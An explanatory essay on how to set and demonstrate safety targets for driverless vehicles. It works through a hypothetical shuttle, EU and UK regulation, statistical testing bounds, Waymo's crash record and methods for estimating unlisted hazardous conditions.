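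The other factors are also uncertain. The figure of one person per 1,000 miles comes from filming the road before the shuttles arrived. Once people learn that a shuttle always stops, they may step out twice as often, which would lower the permissible rate of long misses to 1 in 4,000. The share of misses that injure someone depends on speed. Allocating half of the permitted harm to missed pedestrians is a choice that can't be derived from facts.

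Burton and McDermid go further and argue that measures such as accidents over time become less relevant for complex automated systems. Companies struggle to show with enough confidence that they meet such a target. Conditions vary so much that engineers can infer little about one place from results in another, and past data is a poor guide because both the vehicles and the traffic change. Burton and McDermid want industry-wide standard criteria for particular kinds of scenario, and other indicators that engineers can predict during design and observe in operation. The targets will also need adjusting as fleets grow. At one serious injury per 10 million miles, a fleet of ten shuttles would cause one about every 27 years, while a fleet of 10,000 would cause one every ten days.

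This is a good argument against relying on a single number, but the derivation is still useful. If the detector misses its target by a wide margin, the company knows it has to slow the shuttle down or improve the detector. Even if the detector meets the target, the injury claim is only as reliable as the least well-supported factor in the calculation.

### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks until the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The European Commission's *Article 9* gives no numerical limit and does not specify who decides what is acceptable. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. A company could meet the testing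 requirement with a derivation like the shuttle's, provided it set the target of 6,000 encounters before seeing the results.

"Technically feasible" is potentially stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost. The Commission's original proposal went further, requiring risks to be reduced as far as possible. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the proposal's approach to acceptable risk unworkable and argued for considering reasonableness, weighing costs and benefits, and involving stakeholders more. The final wording is softer, but providers still have to work out how much they must spend to reduce risk as far as is technically feasible.

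Article 9 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had been published by then. It covers providers' quality management, so providers have no harmonised standard on risk management to follow.

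Even in 2028, Article 9 will not bind the shuttle company directly. AI that serves as a safety component in a type-approved vehicle counts as high-risk, but only certain provisions of the Act apply to it, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* explains. Article 9 is not one of those provisions in the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk requirements affect vehicles indirectly, because the Commission must take them into account when it writes detailed approval rules for such components. The provision that requires this, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, has applied since 27 July 2026.

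Burton and McDermid cite a target of 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour from the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published in August 2022. Such a target is of little use until everyone agrees on what counts as a hazardous event. One long miss per million miles would use up the shuttles' entire injury limit. At their average speed of 10 miles an hour, that rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, which exceeds the target a hundredfold if every long miss counts as a hazardous event and tenfold if only serious injuries count.

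In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them, which amounts to a positive risk balance. The draft contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and the government invited comments on it until 9 September 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) states that officials will use the principles to decide whether a vehicle can be authorised for public roads. The principles were still a draft in September, so companies did not yet have a settled test to pass.

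The existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to drive safely, obey traffic rules and recognise when it is leaving its operating domain. It applies to cars that keep their lane, so it is little use for a shuttle driving among pedestrians. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving systems. The Department for Transport discusses the proposed regulation in the section of its June consultation on setting the British safety standard.

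### Who bears the risk, and who chooses the benchmark

A lower average risk can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a region cause 100 serious injuries a year, 60 to people in vehicles and 40 to pedestrians. Automated vehicles reduce the total to 80, with 20 to people in vehicles and 60 to pedestrians. The overall risk balance is positive, but pedestrians are 50% more likely to be seriously injured. Risk can also shift between districts if a company tests every new version of its software in one of them.

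HSE has dealt with this problem with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, the average risk of death from gas across the population of Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, which is in the broadly acceptable band. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks, and their tenants, often young people, faced a much higher risk. HSE let this concern override the low average risk and took firm enforcement action.

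The obvious remedy is to set a limit for each group as well as for the total. British and EU rules take a small step towards this. The draft British principles cover the protection of vulnerable road users, according to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), and Article 9 requires providers to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. However, each group has fewer injuries than the whole population, so it takes longer to tell a real difference from chance. A rule that no group may ever be worse off would also block the vehicles in the example, which spare the region 20 serious injuries a year. A better compromise seems to be an upper limit on risk for every individual, combined with a duty to reduce risk further where it is concentrated. For the 20 people at the bend, this might only require the vehicles to drive slowly there.

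A company can also choose a human benchmark that makes its vehicles look safer. The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and some drivers have old cars without automatic brakes. If the town's car drivers cause one serious injury per 4 million miles, its sober and attentive drivers might cause one per 12 million, and the shuttle would look worse than them. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, faces the same choice when it compares its cars with human drivers. In *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), the Department for Transport promises a higher standard than that of the average driver, and the Act's standard of a careful and competent driver excludes the drunk and the distracted. This benchmark is fairer but much harder to turn into a number, because nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent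 drivers. A regulator may therefore end up judging individual manoeuvres against what such a driver would have done.

Some critics object to balancing harms because a good record does not excuse a negligent act. If a shuttle runs a red light and hits someone, the company cannot defend itself by saying that human drivers would have hit two people. A bus driver who did the same could not defend himself in court by citing 30 years of clean driving. Those who favour comparing average harm can reply that deaths and injuries matter whatever their cause, and that banning vehicles with occasional inexcusable faults could leave more people hurt. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. Average harm helps a regulator decide whether to allow a fleet on the road, while the standard of care determines what the company owes to the people its vehicles encounter.

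A company can be held to standards for both how its system behaves and how much harm it causes. Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal in which the manufacturer submits a concept of safe and ethical operation to one regulator before deployment, and another monitors the accident rate in use. The concept must cover compliance with road rules and the avoidance of at-fault collisions. The Health and Safety Executive similarly expects companies to adopt good practice whatever their estimates of risk, so a dangerous machine needs its guard even if someone uses it for only a minute. By the same reasoning, a company running autonomous shuttles would have to repair a known fault at red lights even if its injury rate were very low.

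The people who bear the risk may have no say in it. Passengers choose to board the shuttle, but someone who walks to school along its route has not agreed to the risk. HSE partly allows for this by setting a limit ten times stricter for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them than for workers, but the people exposed still do not choose the limit. This objection applies at least as strongly to developers of general-purpose AI models, many of whom set their own harm thresholds.

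Public consultation can affect whether a risk is judged tolerable, even when the measured risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British authorities proposed licensing companies that run adventure activities for the young. They acknowledged in the consultation document that the historic risk of death was low and that licensing normally applied to hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations. The public still supported licensing, and the rules came into force in 1996. HSE took this support as evidence that society expects a very high standard of care from anyone who takes children canoeing, though one could call it an overreaction to a single accident. An average death rate could not have revealed that expectation.

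Local consent to driverless vehicles depends on more than the injury rate. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) has a chapter on criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services, which include road danger, congestion, accessibility and how the vehicles behave around emergency services. Another chapter covers job losses among taxi and private hire drivers. A council can refuse consent to a service that would have prevented injuries, and the people who would have been spared will never know it. But HSE accepts that a risk can remain intolerable if the public, through its democratic institutions, considers the controls inadequate, even when experts consider them adequate.

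## What testing and operating records can show

The obvious way to support the shuttle company's claim is to drive the route for a long time and count serious injuries. Let p be the probability of a serious injury in any one mile. If p never changes and each mile is independent of the others, the probability of driving n miles without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very close to e^(−np). The company wants a record so long that a shuttle over the limit would probably have injured someone by the end of it. Engineers usually allow such a shuttle a 5% chance of slipping through, so

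e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

Driving n miles without a serious injury supports a claim that the rate is at most 3/n per mile. The shuttle's limit of one serious injury per 10 million miles therefore requires 30 million miles without one, which would take 30 years for a fleet that drives a million miles a year.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain that 95% confidence in this classical sense means that if the true rate were above the bound, the test would have at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record. It does not mean, as people often assume, that the shuttle has a 95% probability of meeting its limit, because that probability also depends on how likely the shuttle was thought to meet the limit before anyone drove it.

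The test is also hard to pass. A shuttle that exactly meets the limit would injure three people on average in 30 million miles, and would fail the test 95% of the time. To have an even chance of completing that distance without an injury, a shuttle needs a true rate of about one injury per 43 million miles, less than a quarter of the rate the company claims. If one injury occurs, the distance needed rises from 30 million to about 47 million miles.

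### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the same formula, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

Two 1993 papers, Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*, turned this arithmetic into a general argument. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) still cites the infeasibility of showing very high reliability by testing alone as a reason to bring in other evidence.

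A record without failures is weak evidence about a much longer future. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After n hours without a failure, she should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half, to the next n hours also passing without one. Ten thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only about even odds on ten thousand more. To be nearly sure about a billion hours, she must either observe the system for far more than a billion or have some other reason for confidence.

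Redundancy does not solve this problem. If two channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can test each channel separately, but they would have to run both for billions of hours to confirm by testing that joint failures are this rare.

American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a company would have to drive its automated cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. This would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour, and the company would arguably have to start the test again with each new software version.

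Companies could instead count more frequent events. During supervised tests, for example, they record disengagements, when control passes from the software to the human driver. Zhao and colleagues use trends in disengagements to plan tests but warn against treating them as a measure of safety. A driver who has come to trust the software may intervene less often when it matters, and a company can lower the count by discouraging its drivers from taking over.

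### Using what engineers already know

Before the road test, the shuttle's engineers have already run simulations, and they may have proofs about simple parts, such as a back-up that stops the vehicle. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. The assessor first states a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the rates that make the observed record likely. But a complete prior contains far more detail than anyone can justify, and when a test produces few or no failures, that unjustified detail can determine the result.

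Conservative Bayesian inference needs much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for cars, the assessor commits to two beliefs: a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on that rate. The rate has a lower bound because tyres and engines can fail catastrophically even if the software is perfect, and Zhao and colleagues set it at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. Infinitely many priors fit these two beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

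When the record is clean, this worst prior has just two points. A long run without a death is less likely the higher the rate, so the share θ helps the claim least if all of it sits at the top of its permitted range, exactly at ε. The remaining 1 − θ does the most damage just above the claimed bound p. There it contradicts the claim, yet explains the clean record better than any higher rate could. Moving weight anywhere else would only raise the assessor's final confidence, which after n clean miles is

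θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. Suppose the claim is that a car is as safe as a human driver, so that p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the goal needs only 69 million miles without a death. The same formula works for the shuttle if its goal is one serious injury per billion miles.

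| Confidence, before the test, that the rate is a hundred times better than claimed | Death-free miles to match human drivers | Injury-free miles for the shuttle's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 52 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 30 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 7.5 million |
| 95% | none | none |

An assessor needs fewer test miles than the classical 275 million only if they are already at least about 50% confident in the stronger claim. The last row requires no testing, because someone who is already 95% sure of the stronger claim is at least 95% sure of the weaker one. For an assessor who starts at 90%, the road test adds only the last few percentage points of confidence.

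Most of the argument is about where the 90% comes from. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. Engineers may know that fraction for a simple emergency stop, but there is hardly any history for a driverless shuttle that relies on a learned detector. In the shuttle's case, 90% confidence is little more than the company's opinion of its own work.

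Conservative inference also cannot support any bound below ε, however long the test lasts, because the assessor never stated a belief about rates lower than that.

A single death raises the required mileage far more for an assessor who relies on a strong prior than it does in the classical calculation. With 90% prior confidence, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical figure rises from 275 million to about 435 million. This happens because, after a death, the worst prior moves the share θ from ε down to the floor of 10⁻¹⁵. A death would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts heavily against the assessor's favourable belief.

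### When one mile is not independent of the next

All these calculations treat the miles as independent trials, but failures often cluster. Fog, for example, may cause the detector to miss several people in one morning after a year without a miss. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. The trials are independent if λ equals the overall failure rate, and failures cluster if λ is higher.

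They found that an assessor with any doubt that failures are independent can eventually lose confidence as the clean record grows. In the extreme case, λ = 1, the system either works every time or fails every time, so after one success, a long clean record provides no more evidence about it than a short one. But even a very good system with independent failures should fail at some point, so an implausibly long run of successes makes it more likely that the test cases were too easy or that whoever checks the results missed the failures.

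For the shuttle, confidence would fall very far only after billions of injury-free miles, so the ceiling on confidence matters far more than the decline. Suppose the assessor with 90% prior confidence in the goal also gives a 5% probability to bursts. In the worst case, all of that 5% belongs to a shuttle that breaks its limit and fails only in bursts. No number of injury-free miles can rule this shuttle out, so her confidence can never exceed 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or just under 95%. To go higher, she would need evidence about the bursts themselves, for example from driving in fog on purpose.

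A few isolated failures followed by a great many successes can leave an assessor more confident than no failures at all. The isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster and that someone would notice them.

A town council might care less about a bound on the failure rate than about the chance that software will handle a given number of upcoming demands without failure. In 2013 Strigini and Povyakalo used conservative inference to find the lowest value of that chance for software with no recorded failures. Salako and Muhammad generalised the solution in 2025 to allow for past failures and more detailed beliefs about the failure rate. In one example the aim is 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 successes in a row are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior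 gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000, the worst case requires 46,861. The longer test is needed because the assessor no longer relies on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody had grounds to specify.

After one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. For some choices of beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure. Salako and Muhammad also recall an older result by Littlewood and Wright on what to do when engineers repair the fault that caused a failure. Keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count at zero as if the software were new.

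### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly reaching Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, which looked out of reach in 2016. It drove about 50 million of those miles in the last three months. Waymo was carrying paying passengers for most of the total distance, so the miles came too late to inform the decision to start the service.

Waymo publishes its crash counts next to a human benchmark. Its researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For Waymo, they count every crash in which another road user or object touched a moving or temporarily stopped Waymo vehicle, whoever was at fault. The crash counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences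 and percentages. The intervals use the standard formula for rare, independent events and leave out any uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
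| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is a rate of one per 90 million miles. The true rate could plausibly be as high as one per 31 million, which would still be well within the shuttle company's limit. Operating records can therefore support a claim as strong as the one made for the shuttle, though this record came from a fleet hundreds of times larger than ten shuttles.

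The most thorough outside check is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Companies report far smaller collisions than ordinary drivers do, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. A deployed airbag was enough to count a crash, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

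Sixty-four of the crashes involved Waymos without a driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human drivers' rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Waymo said the study supported its own earlier figure of 79% over 56.7 million miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The agreement supports the analysis more than the data, because both studies rely on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. No other company discloses its mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for Waymo's competitors.

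The two sources disagree sharply about individual cities.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) | Change in police-reportable crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% more |

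San Francisco has Waymo's largest reduction in one column and its second smallest in the other. The columns cover different years and kinds of crash, and Austin contributed few miles to the IIHS study. The human benchmark probably matters too. Waymo's own injury rate varies between these cities by a factor of less than two, while the benchmark varies by a factor of more than three, so much of the difference in the reductions comes from the human drivers. Whether another town can expect "82% fewer injuries" therefore depends partly on how often its own drivers injure people.

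### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if nobody had died, the result would have just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, because a fleet no safer than average would have had a 5.2% chance of recording no deaths.

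The record's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries and contains three crashes, so the record does not show whether anyone died. If none of the three was fatal, the evidence falls just short of showing that Waymo does better than the national average. If all three were fatal, Waymo would have 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost the same as the number of deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Either comparison is rough, because the national figure includes freeways and country roads and Waymo's miles in this record do not.

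The stronger evidence on serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. The cars do not drink or look at phones, and they are designed to obey speed limits. When Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans caused these crashes, so the simulations cannot include a fatal mistake that only a machine would make. The title of journalist David Zipper's January 2026 article, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is still correct about deaths, although it is now hard to defend about injuries on the streets where Waymo drives.

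Individual deaths provide little evidence of whether a system is safe. Police told CBS News that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. Waymo's counting rules include such a crash because its car was struck, even though another car hit the man first. The human benchmark also includes such crashes, so leaving this one out would make the comparison less fair.

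### How well the data fit the assumptions

The 3/n bound and related Bayesian bounds assume that future miles will resemble those already driven. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in places with no appreciable snowfall, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. These limits don't undermine the comparison for the streets it covers, but they do mean that 271 million miles in these cities are weak evidence about driving in a snowy city and no evidence about the shuttle.

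Crashes may not be independent, because every car in the fleet runs similar software and one flaw could affect hundreds of cars on the same day. This makes little difference for common injuries. Even if crashes always came in pairs, the interval for injury crashes would widen only from 79–85% to about 78–86%. Outsiders can check for clusters because Waymo publishes the date and place of each crash. But three fatal crashes are far too few to reveal a pattern, and a rare flaw that affects many cars at once may not have appeared yet.

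The least realistic assumption is that the system stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because each release has too few to assess separately. Suppose a new release were ten times as likely as the average one to cause a serious crash. In its first 10 million miles, which the fleet now covers in under three weeks, it would cause about one such crash, and there is a one-in-three chance that it would cause none. The pooled record would barely change. Waymo's recalls, discussed in the next section, show that updates matter. Zhao and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which the assessor states how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old one and carries over the old record on that basis. Waymo judges each release against acceptance criteria beforehand and uses the crash data as a later check on that process, not to approve releases.

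Failures also have to be noticed and counted. Underreporting mostly makes human drivers look safer, because they leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo raises the human injury figure to correct for this, but the reduction would still be about 74% without the correction. IIHS relied on judgement to decide which crashes were reportable, but the difference would disappear only if its researchers had missed about 140 driverless crashes, more than twice the number they counted. Waymo excludes crashes that its vehicles cause without contact, such as when a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, because police data exclude the equivalent human cases. If robotaxis stop in odd places more often than people do, this exclusion makes them look safer relative to human drivers than they are.

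Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver. This is the right comparison for measuring the effect on a city's injuries, though whether it is the right moral standard is a separate question. Waymo lacks the mileage data to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers. Little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers is explained by Waymo's cars being newer. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, bodily injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent human-driven models.

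Robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study, along with the absence of freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The effect of empty cars is real but can't account for most of the difference. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which they deployed fell by the same 82%. Empty seats don't protect pedestrians either, yet crashes that injured pedestrians fell by even more.

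## Hazardous conditions that nobody has listed

From a record like Waymo's, engineers can learn how much harm a fleet has done, but not what will cause its next crash. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken, deals with the search for such causes. It sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous, which gives four areas, as Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality".) For the shuttle, the areas might contain these scenarios:

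| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: someone crosses in daylight and the shuttle stops | Area 2: the engineers know that low sun hides people at the bend |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has thought of a brass band in the road, but the shuttle would stop for it | Area 3: nobody has thought of a horse-drawn carriage, and the shuttle would hit it |

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises how engineers are supposed to shrink the two hazardous areas. They start from the specification, identify hazards and set acceptance criteria. Then they look for weaknesses in the system and for the triggering conditions that would expose them. If the risk is too high, they improve the system or restrict its use, update the specification and begin again. They test the system after this analysis.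 ISO has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios because engineers can stage only the known ones. For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real roads and running long fleet tests. Engineers continue monitoring after release, partly to check whether the estimate of residual risk was right.

Finding a hazardous scenario only moves it from Area 3 to Area 2. It becomes non-hazardous after someone changes the shuttle and checks that the change works. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the same two steps for failures found in simulation.

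In *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, ASAM, a standards body for automotive testing, describes the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting unknown, unsafe ones. That likelihood depends on how often the scenarios occur, so counting them can mislead. Removing 500 hazards that each occur once a century reduces this likelihood less than removing one that occurs every sunny morning.

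### Unknown and rare conditions

Suppose a deer runs across the shuttle's route about once every five years. Because the engineers know this, they can pull a dummy deer across a test track many times and count how often the shuttle fails to brake, rather than wait years for real ones. Multiplying that failure rate by the frequency of deer gives an estimate of the risk.

A condition that nobody has listed may be common. People often crossed away from crosswalks near the site of the Tempe crash, yet Uber's design did not account for them. A condition is unknown if the engineers have not identified it, however often it occurs on the road, and their uncertainty is then called ontological. A company may therefore list many exotic events and still miss an ordinary one, such as a weekly market.

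People outside the engineering team often already know about hazardous conditions that the team hasn't listed. The drivers of the old minibus could probably name several that the shuttle's engineers have never considered, and interviewing them would take an afternoon. Other unlisted conditions are combinations of ones already on the list. The engineers may have tested rain, low sun and a child behind a van separately without asking what happens when all three occur together.

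### Estimating how much is still unseen

Engineers cannot count conditions they have never seen, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. Alan Turing found a way to do this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is based on the number of conditions that have appeared exactly once. Conditions that rare could easily have been missed, so there are probably others like them that have not appeared yet.

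Say the ten shuttles record 6,000 hours of driving, which takes them about 60 days, and reviewers sort everything unusual into types. Twelve types appear exactly once. The estimated rate at which the shuttles will meet types not yet on the list is

12/6,000 hours = 1/500 per hour

or one about every five days of service. The rate should fall as the list grows.

The formula works without any knowledge of how many types exist or how common they are. Suppose type i occurs at random at an average rate of rᵢ per hour. The probability that it has not appeared after T hours is e^(−rᵢT), and the probability that it has appeared exactly once is rᵢT·e^(−rᵢT). Summing over all types gives

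expected rate of meeting unseen types = Σ rᵢe^(−rᵢT)

expected number of types seen once = Σ rᵢT·e^(−rᵢT)

The second sum is exactly T times the first, so dividing the number of types seen once by the hours recorded gives the right rate on average. The count from a single recording varies by chance. A count of 12 is compatible with an average of about 6 to 21, which puts the interval between new types at roughly 290 to 970 hours.

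The calculation assumes that future hours will resemble the recorded ones. Sixty days of summer driving provide no estimate for December. It also assumes that sightings of each type are independent of one another. If a circus stays in town for a week, the cameras might record elephants five times. Elephants then no longer count as a type seen once, although the circus may not return for years. Reviewers also have to notice a new type when it appears, and they will miss some if the software saves only the footage it flagged as odd.

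The estimate also depends on the choice of categories. If reviewers distinguish umbrellas by colour instead of treating "person with umbrella" as one type, many more types will appear exactly once and the estimate will rise, even though the street is the same. The company should therefore fix its categories before it starts counting, preferably based on differences that affect the detector.

Even a perfect estimate of how often the shuttles meet unlisted conditions would not show whether those conditions are dangerous. At the shuttles' average speed of 10 miles an hour, the company's limit works out to one serious injury per million hours. If the shuttles meet an unlisted condition every 500 hours, they stay within the limit only if at most one in 2,000 of these encounters ends in a serious injury, and the estimate does not measure that fraction. The engineers could restrict the count to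 types of condition that made a shuttle brake late, but these will be few. If none of them has appeared exactly once, the formula gives an implausible rate of zero.

### The heavy-tail argument

A natural way to develop a driverless vehicle is to drive it, see what goes wrong, fix that and drive on. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may never make a vehicle safe enough. His argument rests on four premises:

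1. A very large number of different conditions can make the vehicle behave hazardously.
2. Each of them is so rare that a test programme will probably never meet it.
3. Together they carry much of the risk.
4. Engineers fix a condition only after meeting it, and the fix helps with that condition alone.

If all four hold, each fix removes only a tiny share of the risk, and the vehicle stops getting noticeably safer long before the engineers run out of things to fix. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare cases add up to a large share of the total.

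Two hypothetical vehicles illustrate how much this matters. Both start with a rate of one hazardous event per 100,000 miles, and their engineers immediately and perfectly fix every hazardous condition they encounter.

| | 10 conditions, each occurring once per million miles | 10,000 conditions, each occurring once per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions found and fixed in 3 million miles | 9 or 10 | about 30 |
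| Hazardous events after the fixes | one per 2 million miles | one per 100,300 miles |

The engineers of the second vehicle fix three times as many conditions and achieve almost nothing.

They could have known this beforehand. If both vehicles drive 3 million miles without any fixes, each will have about 30 hazardous events. In the first vehicle, the same ten conditions cause these events, and only one or two of the conditions occur exactly once. In the second, nearly all 30 events have different causes. The Good–Turing estimate for events caused by unseen hazards is therefore about one per 2 million miles for the first vehicle and one per 100,000 for the second. These are the rates that remain after the fixes.

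A log of hazardous events sorted by cause would therefore help to test the argument. The tail is heavy if nearly every event still has a new cause after millions of miles and the total rate hardly falls from one software version to the next. It is not heavy if old causes keep recurring and new ones stop appearing. The log should include near misses, since serious crashes are too few to sort, and should give more weight to events that could have killed someone.

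The fourth premise is the most doubtful for a learned detector. Training on pictures of carriages may also help it detect handcarts and people on horseback. Engineers can check this by setting aside some of the failures they have found, fixing the rest, and counting how many of the set-aside failures also disappear. A cautious general response, such as slowing down whenever the software's confidence is low, would also help with conditions nobody has met. Koopman concluded that vehicles must cope with novelty and detect when they encounter something unexpected.

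Waymo's cars have had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so any rare hazardous conditions that remain have so far caused little serious harm on the streets where the cars drive. But three crashes are far too few to show whether the remaining risk comes from a handful of recurring causes or from thousands of rare ones.

### Ways of searching

Engineers can also look for hazardous conditions without waiting to meet them. Each method misses something different.

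| Method | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario database with a coverage measure | Listed combinations that nobody has tested | Conditions missing from the list |
| Simulation | What happens in scenes too dangerous or rare to stage | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
| Deliberate search for failures | Combinations that make the system fail | How often they occur on the road |
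| Causal model of the environment | Which conditions tend to coincide, and why | Causes that nobody put into the model |
| Driving on real roads | Conditions that nobody imagined | Most conditions too rare for the mileage driven |

A coverage measure is the share of listed scenarios that engineers have tested. Suppose the shuttle company's database combines five kinds of weather, four of lighting, six kinds of road user, five positions on the road and three speeds, which makes 1,800 scenarios. The company has tested 1,620 of them, so coverage is 90%. Adding the wedding carriages as a seventh kind of road user raises the total to 2,100 scenarios, and the same tests now cover only 77%. The 90% figure didn't measure whether the list was complete. It is still useful, because the 180 listed scenarios left untested may include a hazardous one.

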